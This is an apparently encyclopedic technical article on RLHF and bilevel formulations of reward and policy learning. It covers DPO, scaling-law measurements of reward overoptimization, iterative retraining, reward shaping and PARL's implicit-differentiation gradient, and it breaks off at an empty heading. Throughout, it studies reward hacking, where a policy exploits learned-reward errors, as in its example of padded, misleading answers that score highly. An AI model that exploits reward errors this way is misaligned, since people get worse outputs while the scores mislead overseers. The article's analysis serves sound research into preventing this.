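# Bilevel Formulations of Learning from Human Preferences

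## How reward models and policies are trained, and two ways this fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. It produces a reward model, a function that scores outputs, and a policy, which is the system itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers usually fit the reward model to the human judgments first and then train the policy to score well on it. Bilevel formulations, which are motivated by failures of this procedure, treat the two steps as one nested problem, in which the choice made in one step takes into account how it will change the result of the other.

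### The sequential pipeline

The standard procedure has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes for statisticians. In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. The resulting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for the later stages.

The second stage collects comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for a prompt $x$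 depends only on the difference in their rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, developers then choose the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing

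$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The reward model itself is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons reveal differences in reward and never its absolute level.

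In the third stage the developer freezes the reward model and trains the policy to maximize

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

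This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. The constant $Z(x)$ rescales these products to sum to one. With a large $\beta$ the policy stays close to the reference, and with a small $\beta$ nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring response. Computing $Z(x)$ directly is infeasible for a language model because it is a sum over every possible text, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

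### Reading the reward off the policy

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two responses to the same prompt counts, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model. It has the shape of the earlier Bradley–Terry loss, but the learned scores give way to $h_w$ and $h_l$, the rewards that the policy itself implies for the preferred response and the other one:

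$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(h_w - h_l)\big], \qquad h_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} \quad (i = w, l).$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The developer trains the policy directly on the comparisons, as in ordinary classification, and skips the reinforcement learning. The method loses no expressiveness, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that under mild assumptions every reward function has an equivalent of this form. Two reward functions are equivalent here if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The original version of DPO still learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it depends on where those comparisons came from, as the sequential pipeline does.

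### Overoptimization and distribution mismatch

Reward overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising under optimization while true utility, meaning what people want, stalls or falls. Distribution mismatch occurs when the developer fits the reward model on outputs unlike those that the optimized policy produces. Writers often treat the two as the same problem because distribution mismatch so often leads to overoptimization.

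An invented example shows the link. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is correct and 100 words long, B is wrong and 50 words long, and C is 300 words of padding that misleads the reader. Their true utilities are 1, 0 and −1. The reference policy produces A 60 percent of the time, B 39 percent and C 1 percent. A developer samples pairs from it and collects thirty comparisons. C happens never to come up, and A beats B in 22 of the thirty, which under the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by ln(22/8), or about 1. If length is the reward model's only feature, the fit awards one unit of reward per extra 50 words: 0 for B, 1 for A and 5 for C. It matches every pattern in the data. The closed-form solution then gives these policies as the penalty weakens:

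| Penalty weight β | Probability of C | Mean learned reward | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 0.04 |

Learned reward rises with each row of the table. True utility rises slightly and then falls sharply, because optimization has moved the policy onto an answer that the comparisons never tested. Theorists describe the same problem in terms of coverage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines coverage by the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and that response's probability under the process that generated the data. In the last row, this ratio is 42 for answer C.

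Mismatch does no harm when the reward model happens to extrapolate correctly, and overoptimization can occur without mismatch. Suppose people in the example had compared all three pairs equally often, in large numbers. C loses to both of the shorter answers, so the best-fitting slope on length would now be negative and B would get the highest score. Strong optimization would move the policy to B, which has a true utility of zero, even though the data covered every answer well. This happens because a reward function that is linear in length can't rank 100 words above both 50 and 300. Noise can also cause overoptimization without mismatch. With only three comparisons between A and B, the worse answer wins at least two of them about 18 percent of the time, and the developer then optimizes the policy in the wrong direction even though the data covered both answers.

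The remedy depends on the type of failure. Collecting comparisons on the policy's new outputs addresses mismatch, but it does not fix a reward class that is too simple.

### Measuring the effect

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of reward model overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. With it they labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score, using both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned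 reward.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With distance from the initial policy defined as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The constants here are fitted values, unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = \exp(\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1)$ for reinforcement learning. Later accounts sometimes misstate the formulas. Raheja and Pochhi, for instance, give what is essentially the best-of-$n$ curve as the one for reinforcement learning.

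Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ term, so their curves turned down later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance.

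Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which is part of the standard recipe. The penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance, but the gold score depended only on the distance. Penalizing the policy therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

They also interpreted the two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high learned reward then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is the learned gain times $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$. The gold score rises less than the learned score but never falls, and they connected this shortfall with the $\alpha$ term. They attributed the downturn in gold score mainly to outputs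 outside the reward model's training distribution, with answer length as their example, and connected it with $\beta$. This is an interpretation of the fits, since no experiment in the study varied noise and distribution mismatch separately. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in calling the eventual decline in quality "a structural guarantee", because normally distributed noise alone does not cause a decline.

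The study did not capture any gap between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model provided both the labels and the final evaluation. Most later work has the same limitation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimization.

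Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. If rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean, and no policy can do better in expectation. The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of $M$, and squaring $M$ raises the best achievable gain by about 41 percent.

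Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variance in peak gold reward, against 57 percent for linear growth. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and did slightly better than the predicted curve when labels were noisy, so the experiments establish slow growth more firmly than the square root. They only selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy, without training a new one, and their theory assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to decide which pairs to compare next.

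A reward model's performance on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to its behaviour under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some with a bare verdict and others by reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold evaluator on human-written stories. Yet when each judge supplied the preferences for training a policy on its own fresh outputs, the bare-verdict judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. In one run, with judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained by the bare-verdict judge peaked at 961. The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold evaluator was itself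 a bare-verdict model, which may have biased the ratings towards bare-verdict judges. A follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Still, this reversal is what one would expect if errors outside the fixed test distribution matter most.

### Iterative RLHF, the usual remedy

Developers commonly address mismatch by continuing to collect data. In iterative RLHF, the developer samples pairs of responses from the latest policy, obtains new preference labels for them, refits the reward model, optimizes the policy against it, and starts again. Each new reward model is therefore trained on outputs similar to those it scores, at least at the start of the round.

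Gao and colleagues derived what this ought to achieve. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of $d/k$ each, and assume that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. The final gold score is then

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,\big(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k\big),$$

an improvement of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ over a single round. Returns diminish with the number of rounds, and the shortfall that they had connected with $\alpha$ stays where it was.

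Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but for most variants the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant. Fitting each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the policy from the reference policy each round was the safe choice, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The models are very small by current standards and the labels came from a model, but the results are consistent with the prediction that repeated retraining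 reduces overoptimization, with diminishing returns, and does not eliminate it.

Retraining also requires new labels in every round. Some other corrections need fewer new labels. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to existing comparisons that resemble the new policy's outputs.

### Bilevel problems and Stackelberg games

Iterative RLHF reacts to the policy's movement after it has happened. A bilevel problem builds the movement into the optimization. It is an optimization problem with the solution of another one as a constraint:

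$$\min_{u}\; F\big(u, v^*(u)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^*(u) \in \arg\min_{v}\, G(u, v).$$

In a bilevel problem, $u$ is chosen to optimize the upper-level objective $F$, which depends on both $u$ and $v$, where $v$ is the best response to $u$ under the lower-level criterion $G$. When two players control the two levels, they play a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to $u$ first, anticipating the follower's reply, and the follower observes $u$ and replies with the optimal $v$.

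A bridge toll is an everyday example. Suppose 1,000 drivers a day would cross a bridge if it were free, and every euro of toll sends 100 of them to a slower free road. The city is the leader and wants to maximize revenue. The drivers are the followers, and each crosses only if the time saved is worth the toll. At a toll of 2 euros, the city counts 800 cars a day. If it assumed that traffic was fixed, it would expect a 10-euro toll to raise 8,000 euros a day, but nobody would cross. If it accounts for how drivers respond, it maximizes $t(1000 - 100t)$ over the toll $t$, charges 5 euros, and collects 2,500 euros a day from 500 cars.

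If the follower has several equally good replies, the problem also needs a rule for choosing among them. The KL-penalized policy objective doesn't need such a rule because it has a unique closed-form solution for any given reward function. PARL, the first paper to claim a bilevel formulation of RLHF, makes the reward model the leader and the policy the follower, while other formulations reverse these roles.

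## When the two problems are really coupled

Writing RLHF as a nested problem does not by itself change the result. Suppose the reward model leads. The developer chooses its parameters $\phi$, and the policy replies with $\pi^*(\phi)$, the best policy for that reward. If the developer minimizes an objective $F(\phi, \pi^*(\phi))$, its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi} + \Big(\frac{d\pi^*}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}.$$

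The hypergradient is the sum of two effects on the developer's objective $F$: the direct effect of changing the reward parameters $\phi$, and the indirect effect through the resulting change in the policy. If $F$ does not depend on the policy, the indirect effect is zero, and the developer can choose $\phi$ first and train the policy afterwards with the same result as solving the two problems together.

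### Fixed comparisons leave nothing to nest

The ordinary preference loss does not depend on the policy under training, because it is computed on a fixed dataset of comparisons. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own bilevel formulation, which maximizes a weighted sum of fit to human demonstrations and fit to comparisons. They call the two levels "completely decomposable" when the weight on demonstrations is zero. The problem then reduces to ordinary reward modelling followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

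A bilevel solver that has only fixed comparisons therefore fails in the same ways as the sequential pipeline. In the earlier padded-answer example, the reward model that scored answers by length had an average loss of 0.58 on its comparisons. That loss stays the same however often the policy produces the padded answer, so the nested problem has the same solution as the sequential one.

The same is true of DPO, although it uses one network as both reward model and policy. If that network can represent any policy, the policy that minimizes the original DPO loss is the one the pipeline would have reached.

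The two problems are coupled only if each depends on the other. When the policy is optimized at the upper level, its objective always contains the reward model. But if the comparisons are fixed, the fitted reward model is the same whatever the policy does, so the two problems can be solved one after the other.

### How the policy enters the objective

The two problems can be coupled through the data. If people compare pairs of responses that the policy produced, then changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the pairs and therefore the loss the developer uses to judge the reward. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) builds its formulation on this dependence.

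Demonstrations also couple the two problems. A developer may want the policy trained on a reward to be likely to produce the answers people wrote. This criterion depends on the reward parameters only through the policy. Li and colleagues therefore need samples from the policy to compute the gradient of their demonstration term, whereas the gradient of their preference term doesn't involve the policy.

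Coupling also arises without any such data, when the designer's utility differs from the reward that the designer hands to the policy. Write $u$ for the utility and $r$ for the reward. For each prompt the designer solves

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[u(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \quad 0 \le r \le B.$$

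Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* that setting $r = u$, as the sequential pipeline does, is usually not the best choice.

### A designer who exaggerates

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The better one has utility 1 and the other 0, but the reference policy produces the better one only 10 percent of the time. Let $\beta = 1$. If the designer gives the better response a reward of $R$ and the other a reward of 0, the policy produces the better one with probability

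$$\frac{0.1\,e^{R}}{0.1\,e^{R} + 0.9}.$$

If the designer uses the true utility, $R = 1$, as the reward, the trained policy gives the preferred response with probability 0.23. That probability rises to 0.69 with a reward of 3 and 0.94 with a reward of 5. A designer who anticipates the KL penalty therefore exaggerates the reward. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a political prompt, where the reference policy favours a left-leaning response but the user wants a neutral one.

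Exaggerating the utility helps because the policy's objective includes a KL penalty that the designer's objective lacks. If the designer's objective included the same penalty, the two objectives would coincide, and the true utility would be the best reward to give the policy. The case for exaggerating therefore depends on the penalty's purpose. Wang and colleagues regard it as a way to keep the text fluent, with the side effect of preserving the reference policy's biases. On that view, the designer is right to compensate for it. But developers also use the penalty because they distrust the reward model far from its training data, and in that case compensating for the penalty removes the protection.

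The bound $B$ is what stops the designer from raising the reward without limit. Wang and colleagues derive the best reward within that bound from one derivative. If $\bar u$ is the policy's current mean utility, then raising the reward of response $y$ changes the mean at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u]}{\partial r(x,y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\big(u(x,y) - \bar u\big).$$

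Any response that is better than the current average deserves more reward, up to the maximum, and any response that is worse deserves less, down to zero. The optimal reward is therefore a step: $B$ above a threshold $m$ and 0 below it. The threshold must equal the mean utility of the policy that results. To find it, one solves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,(u(x,y) - m)\big] = 0,$$

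where $w(y)$ is $e^{B/\beta}$ for responses at or above the threshold and 1 for the rest. The left side falls steadily as $m$ rises, so repeated halving of an interval finds the unique solution, and samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate the expectation.

With more than two responses, the step is not the same as rewarding the best one. Take three responses with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70, again with $\beta = 1$, and let $B = 2$. Four possible rewards then lead to these policies:

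| Rewards for the three responses | Probabilities | Mean utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (true utility) | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2, 0, 0 (best response only) | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 2, 2, 0 (optimal step) | 0.03, 0.73, 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 3.28, 1.64, 0 (true utility × 1.64) | 0.11, 0.61, 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

The best response is too rare for a bounded reward to make it common, so the designer does better by promoting the middling one as well. The reward in the last row exceeds the bound of 2, but it produces a policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy as the step reward does, and with higher mean utility. In general, for any given KL divergence, a rescaled version of the true utility produces the highest mean utility. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so rescaling the reward is the same as changing the penalty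 weight. The step reward is optimal only because the designer's rewards are bounded.

With that limit, no response can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the table, the step makes the rarest response 2.5 times as likely, while the rescaled utility makes it 11 times as likely. A reward model is trained on the fewest comparisons for rare responses, so capping this ratio limits the damage from an untested score. The guarantee is weaker for the decoding methods that Wang and colleagues use in practice, which apply rewards token by token. For these methods, the proven limit on KL divergence grows from $B/\beta$ to $TB/\beta$, where $T$ is the maximum response length in tokens.

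### What happens when the utility estimate is wrong

In practice, $u$ is a reward model learned from comparisons. Suppose it ranks the two responses in the wrong order, so that the response with a reference probability of 0.1 is really the worse one. The reference policy then has a true mean utility of 0.90. Using the mistaken estimate as the reward lowers this to 0.77, and exaggerating it with a reward of 5 lowers it to 0.06. Solving the nested problem exactly makes the result worse because the leader's optimization accounts for the policy's response but not for the error in $u$. This kind of coupling therefore does not fix reward overoptimization and, without a bound on the reward, makes it worse.

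The experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this account. They steered language models during decoding, without retraining them, by adding estimated rewards to the model's scores for candidate tokens. They replaced the hard step with a smooth version, $B\,\sigma(\alpha(u - m))$, because the step gives many responses the same reward and changes abruptly at the threshold. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on two preference datasets with two decoding methods. One method failed to improve one of the models even with unshaped rewards, which left six combinations of model, dataset and method.

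In all six, the shaped reward achieved the highest average score. In one, the untouched model scored 2.76, unshaped rewards raised this to 3.23, and shaped rewards raised it to 3.33. In another, unshaped rewards reached 3.10 and shaped ones 3.37. Wang and colleagues had first tuned the penalty weight for the unshaped method, so a badly chosen penalty does not explain the difference. However, the scores come from the same reward model that steered the decoding, and overoptimization inflates that model's scores.

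They therefore also asked GPT-4 to compare responses. It rated their method's responses as good as or better than those from unshaped rewards about 67 percent of the time. Ties count as successes in this figure, so a method only as good as the baseline would still score above 50 percent, and the advantage is smaller than it looks.

A separate experiment shows directly that strong rewards can do harm. As Wang and colleagues increased the reward strength $1/\beta$ without any bound, the learned reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the untouched model's fell below 40 percent. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented the decline, but a large bound combined with a sharp threshold eventually made results worse.

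Wang and colleagues also tested their method with a flawed guide. Adding random noise to the reward barely changed the average score, which was 3.31 with the noise and 3.33 without it. But independent noise is a mild test, because optimization exploits systematic errors that favour particular kinds of response. Scoring the output with a different reward model comes closer to testing for such errors. Shaping still helped in all three tests of this kind, raising the score from 3.20 to 3.40 in one. In another, where the guide and the evaluator ranked 40 percent of response pairs differently, the score only rose from −4.58 to −4.52. The evaluators use different scales, so these gains are not strictly comparable, but Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the disagreement.

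### Stable points and bilevel optima

When the policy influences the reward-learning objective, choosing a reward by anticipating how the policy will change can lead to a different result from repeatedly adjusting the reward to the latest policy, as iterative RLHF does.

In the toll bridge example, $1000 - 100t$ cars cross each day at a toll of $t$ euros. Suppose that enforcement costs the city $100t^2$ euros a day, because higher tolls tempt more drivers to evade them. A city that takes today's traffic $q$ as given maximizes $tq - 100t^2$ and sets the toll at $q/200$. Starting from 2 euros, it counts 800 cars and raises the toll to 4. It then counts 600 and lowers the toll to 3, counts 700 and raises it to 3.50, and eventually settles at 3.33. This is a stable point, because the best toll for the current traffic is also the toll that produces that traffic. The city earns 1,111 euros a day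 after enforcement costs.

The bilevel optimum is a toll of 2.50, which would earn the city 1,250. The city can't reach it by reacting to traffic, because at 2.50 it would count 750 cars and raise the toll to 3.75. Each adjustment uses only the first part of the derivative, $q - 200t$, and leaves out the second, $-100t$, which is the revenue lost as drivers turn away.

Performative prediction is the study of this problem for predictive models whose use changes the data that they later meet. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the prediction loss. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces:

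$$\theta_{\text{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when the data are allowed to change with it:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

By definition, the optimal model's loss, measured on the data it produces, is never higher than the stable model's. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that in general neither optimality nor stability implies the other, and that the optimal model may not be the best fit to its own data. Repeated retraining searches for stable models. Theorists have found conditions under which it converges to a stable model with nearly minimal loss, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can also be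 far from optimal. The paper develops methods that minimize the loss with its feedback included, under conditions that make this problem convex, which a convex loss function alone does not guarantee.

Iterative RLHF has the same structure, with the reward model as $\theta$ and comparisons of the policy's outputs as the data. Each round refits the reward model to the latest comparisons as if they were fixed. If the process converges, it reaches a stable point. Chakraborty and colleagues criticize iterative RLHF because its refitting step ignores how the data depend on the policy.

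Alternating between the two models therefore doesn't settle whether a method is bilevel. The algorithms of Chakraborty and colleagues and of Li and colleagues both alternate between policy and reward updates, but they are bilevel because their reward updates estimate the full hypergradient, including the part that comes from the policy's dependence on the reward.

A bilevel optimum can also be worse for people than a stable point, because it is optimal only for the upper-level objective. Suppose two responses have true utilities of 2 and 0, the reference policy produces them equally often, and $\beta = 1$. A reward model with the correct difference of 2 is stable because it matches people's choices between the two responses, and the policy produces the better one 88 percent of the time. Now suppose the developer minimizes the prediction loss on independently drawn pairs of the policy's outputs,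 taking into account how the policy will change in response to the reward model. When both outputs in a pair are the same, the label is a coin flip that no reward model can predict. The developer can make such pairs rarer by understating the difference, which keeps the policy closer to an even mixture. The optimum is a difference of about 1.1, which lowers the average loss from 0.62 to 0.59 but means the policy produces the better response only 75 percent of the time. Leaving identical pairs out of the loss removes the incentive to understate the difference in this example. With more than two responses, a similar incentive can remain, because a reward model also has a lower loss on pairs where people strongly favor one response than on close comparisons, and the developer can steer the policy towards producing such pairs.

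## The reward model as leader

In PARL, which Chakraborty and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, the reward model is the leader. The developer chooses a reward function knowing that the policy will adapt to it, and judges the function by how well it predicts people's choices between the adapted policy's outputs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) instead describe the policy as the natural leader in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*.

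### The two levels

Chakraborty and colleagues wrote PARL for agents that act over many steps, such as simulated robots. At step $h$ the agent is in state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$, and the reward model gives that pair a score $r_\phi(s_h,a_h)$. People compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. For given reward parameters $\phi$, the lower level finds the policy parameters $\theta$ that maximize the expected total reward:

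$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta V(\phi,\theta), \qquad V(\phi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r_\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Unlike the language-model objective, this one has no KL penalty.

The upper level scores the reward model on pairs of trajectories that this policy produces:

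$$\max_\phi F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\rho(\cdot;\,\theta^*(\phi)),\;y}\big[\,y\log P_\phi(\tau_0\succ\tau_1) + (1-y)\log P_\phi(\tau_1\succ\tau_0)\,\big].$$

Here $\rho(\tau;\theta)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces trajectory $\tau$, and the label $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $\tau_0$ and 0 otherwise. $P_\phi$ is the Bradley–Terry probability, computed from the difference between the two trajectories' summed rewards. The bracketed expression is the ordinary preference log-likelihood. The new element is the distribution under the expectation, which depends on $\phi$ through the policy.

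RLHF is a special case of the PARL framework. The designer in PARL maximizes the expected value of any chosen utility over the trained policy's trajectories, plus an optional term that depends only on the reward parameters. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm learns to carry parts to a workbench, and the designer places the bench where the trained arm uses the least energy. In RLHF, the designer instead maximizes the log-likelihood of people's choices.

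### Differentiating through the policy

Write $f_\phi$ for the log-likelihood of one labelled pair. The objective $F$ is a sum over all possible labelled pairs of $f_\phi$ times the pair's probability, and both factors depend on $\phi$. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi f_\phi\big]}_{\text{fitting term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f_\phi\,\big(\nabla_\phi\log\rho(\tau_0;\theta^*(\phi)) + \nabla_\phi\log\rho(\tau_1;\theta^*(\phi))\big)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}}.$$

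The fitting term is the gradient from ordinary reward modelling on the same pairs. The sampling term favours changes to the reward that lead the policy to produce pairs with a higher log-likelihood.

The physics of the environment does not depend on $\phi$, and neither does a person's choice between two given trajectories. Only the policy's action probabilities remain in the sampling term:

$$\nabla_\phi\log\rho(\tau;\theta^*(\phi)) = \sum_h \nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a_h\mid s_h).$$

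Chakraborty and colleagues say that earlier RLHF left out both this derivative of the policy with respect to the reward and the expectation over trajectories from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Their claim about the derivative is better supported, because they also describe earlier methods as iterative, and those methods therefore approximated the expectation at least at the start of each round.

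Computing the derivative requires knowing how the best policy moves when the reward changes, without a formula for the best policy. Implicit differentiation supplies this. At the optimum the policy gradient is zero, and it stays zero as $\phi$ varies because $\theta^*(\phi)$ moves along with it:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)) = 0 \quad\text{for every } \phi.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\phi$ gives

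$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V + \nabla_\phi\theta^*\;\nabla^2_\theta V = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\phi\theta^* = -\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V\,\big[\nabla^2_\theta V\big]^{-1}.$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V$ measures how a change in the reward alters the policy gradient. The inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, converts that into a distance. Where the objective curves sharply around its peak, the peak moves only a little. The chain rule then yields the missing piece of the sampling term:

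$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a\mid s) = -\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V\,\big[\nabla^2_\theta V\big]^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*(\phi)}.$$

A one-step choice between two responses can check the implicit differentiation formula. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between them, let the policy choose the higher-scoring one with probability $\pi = \sigma(\theta)$, and add a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards a fifty-fifty reference policy. The policy gradient is $\pi(1-\pi)(\Delta-\beta\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta^* = \Delta/\beta$. At this optimum, the mixed derivative in $\theta$ and $\Delta$ is $\pi(1-\pi)$ and the second derivative in $\theta$ is $-\beta\pi(1-\pi)$. The formula divides the first by the negative of the second, which gives $1/\beta$ and matches the derivative of $\Delta/\beta$ with respect to $\Delta$.

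### The A-PARL algorithm

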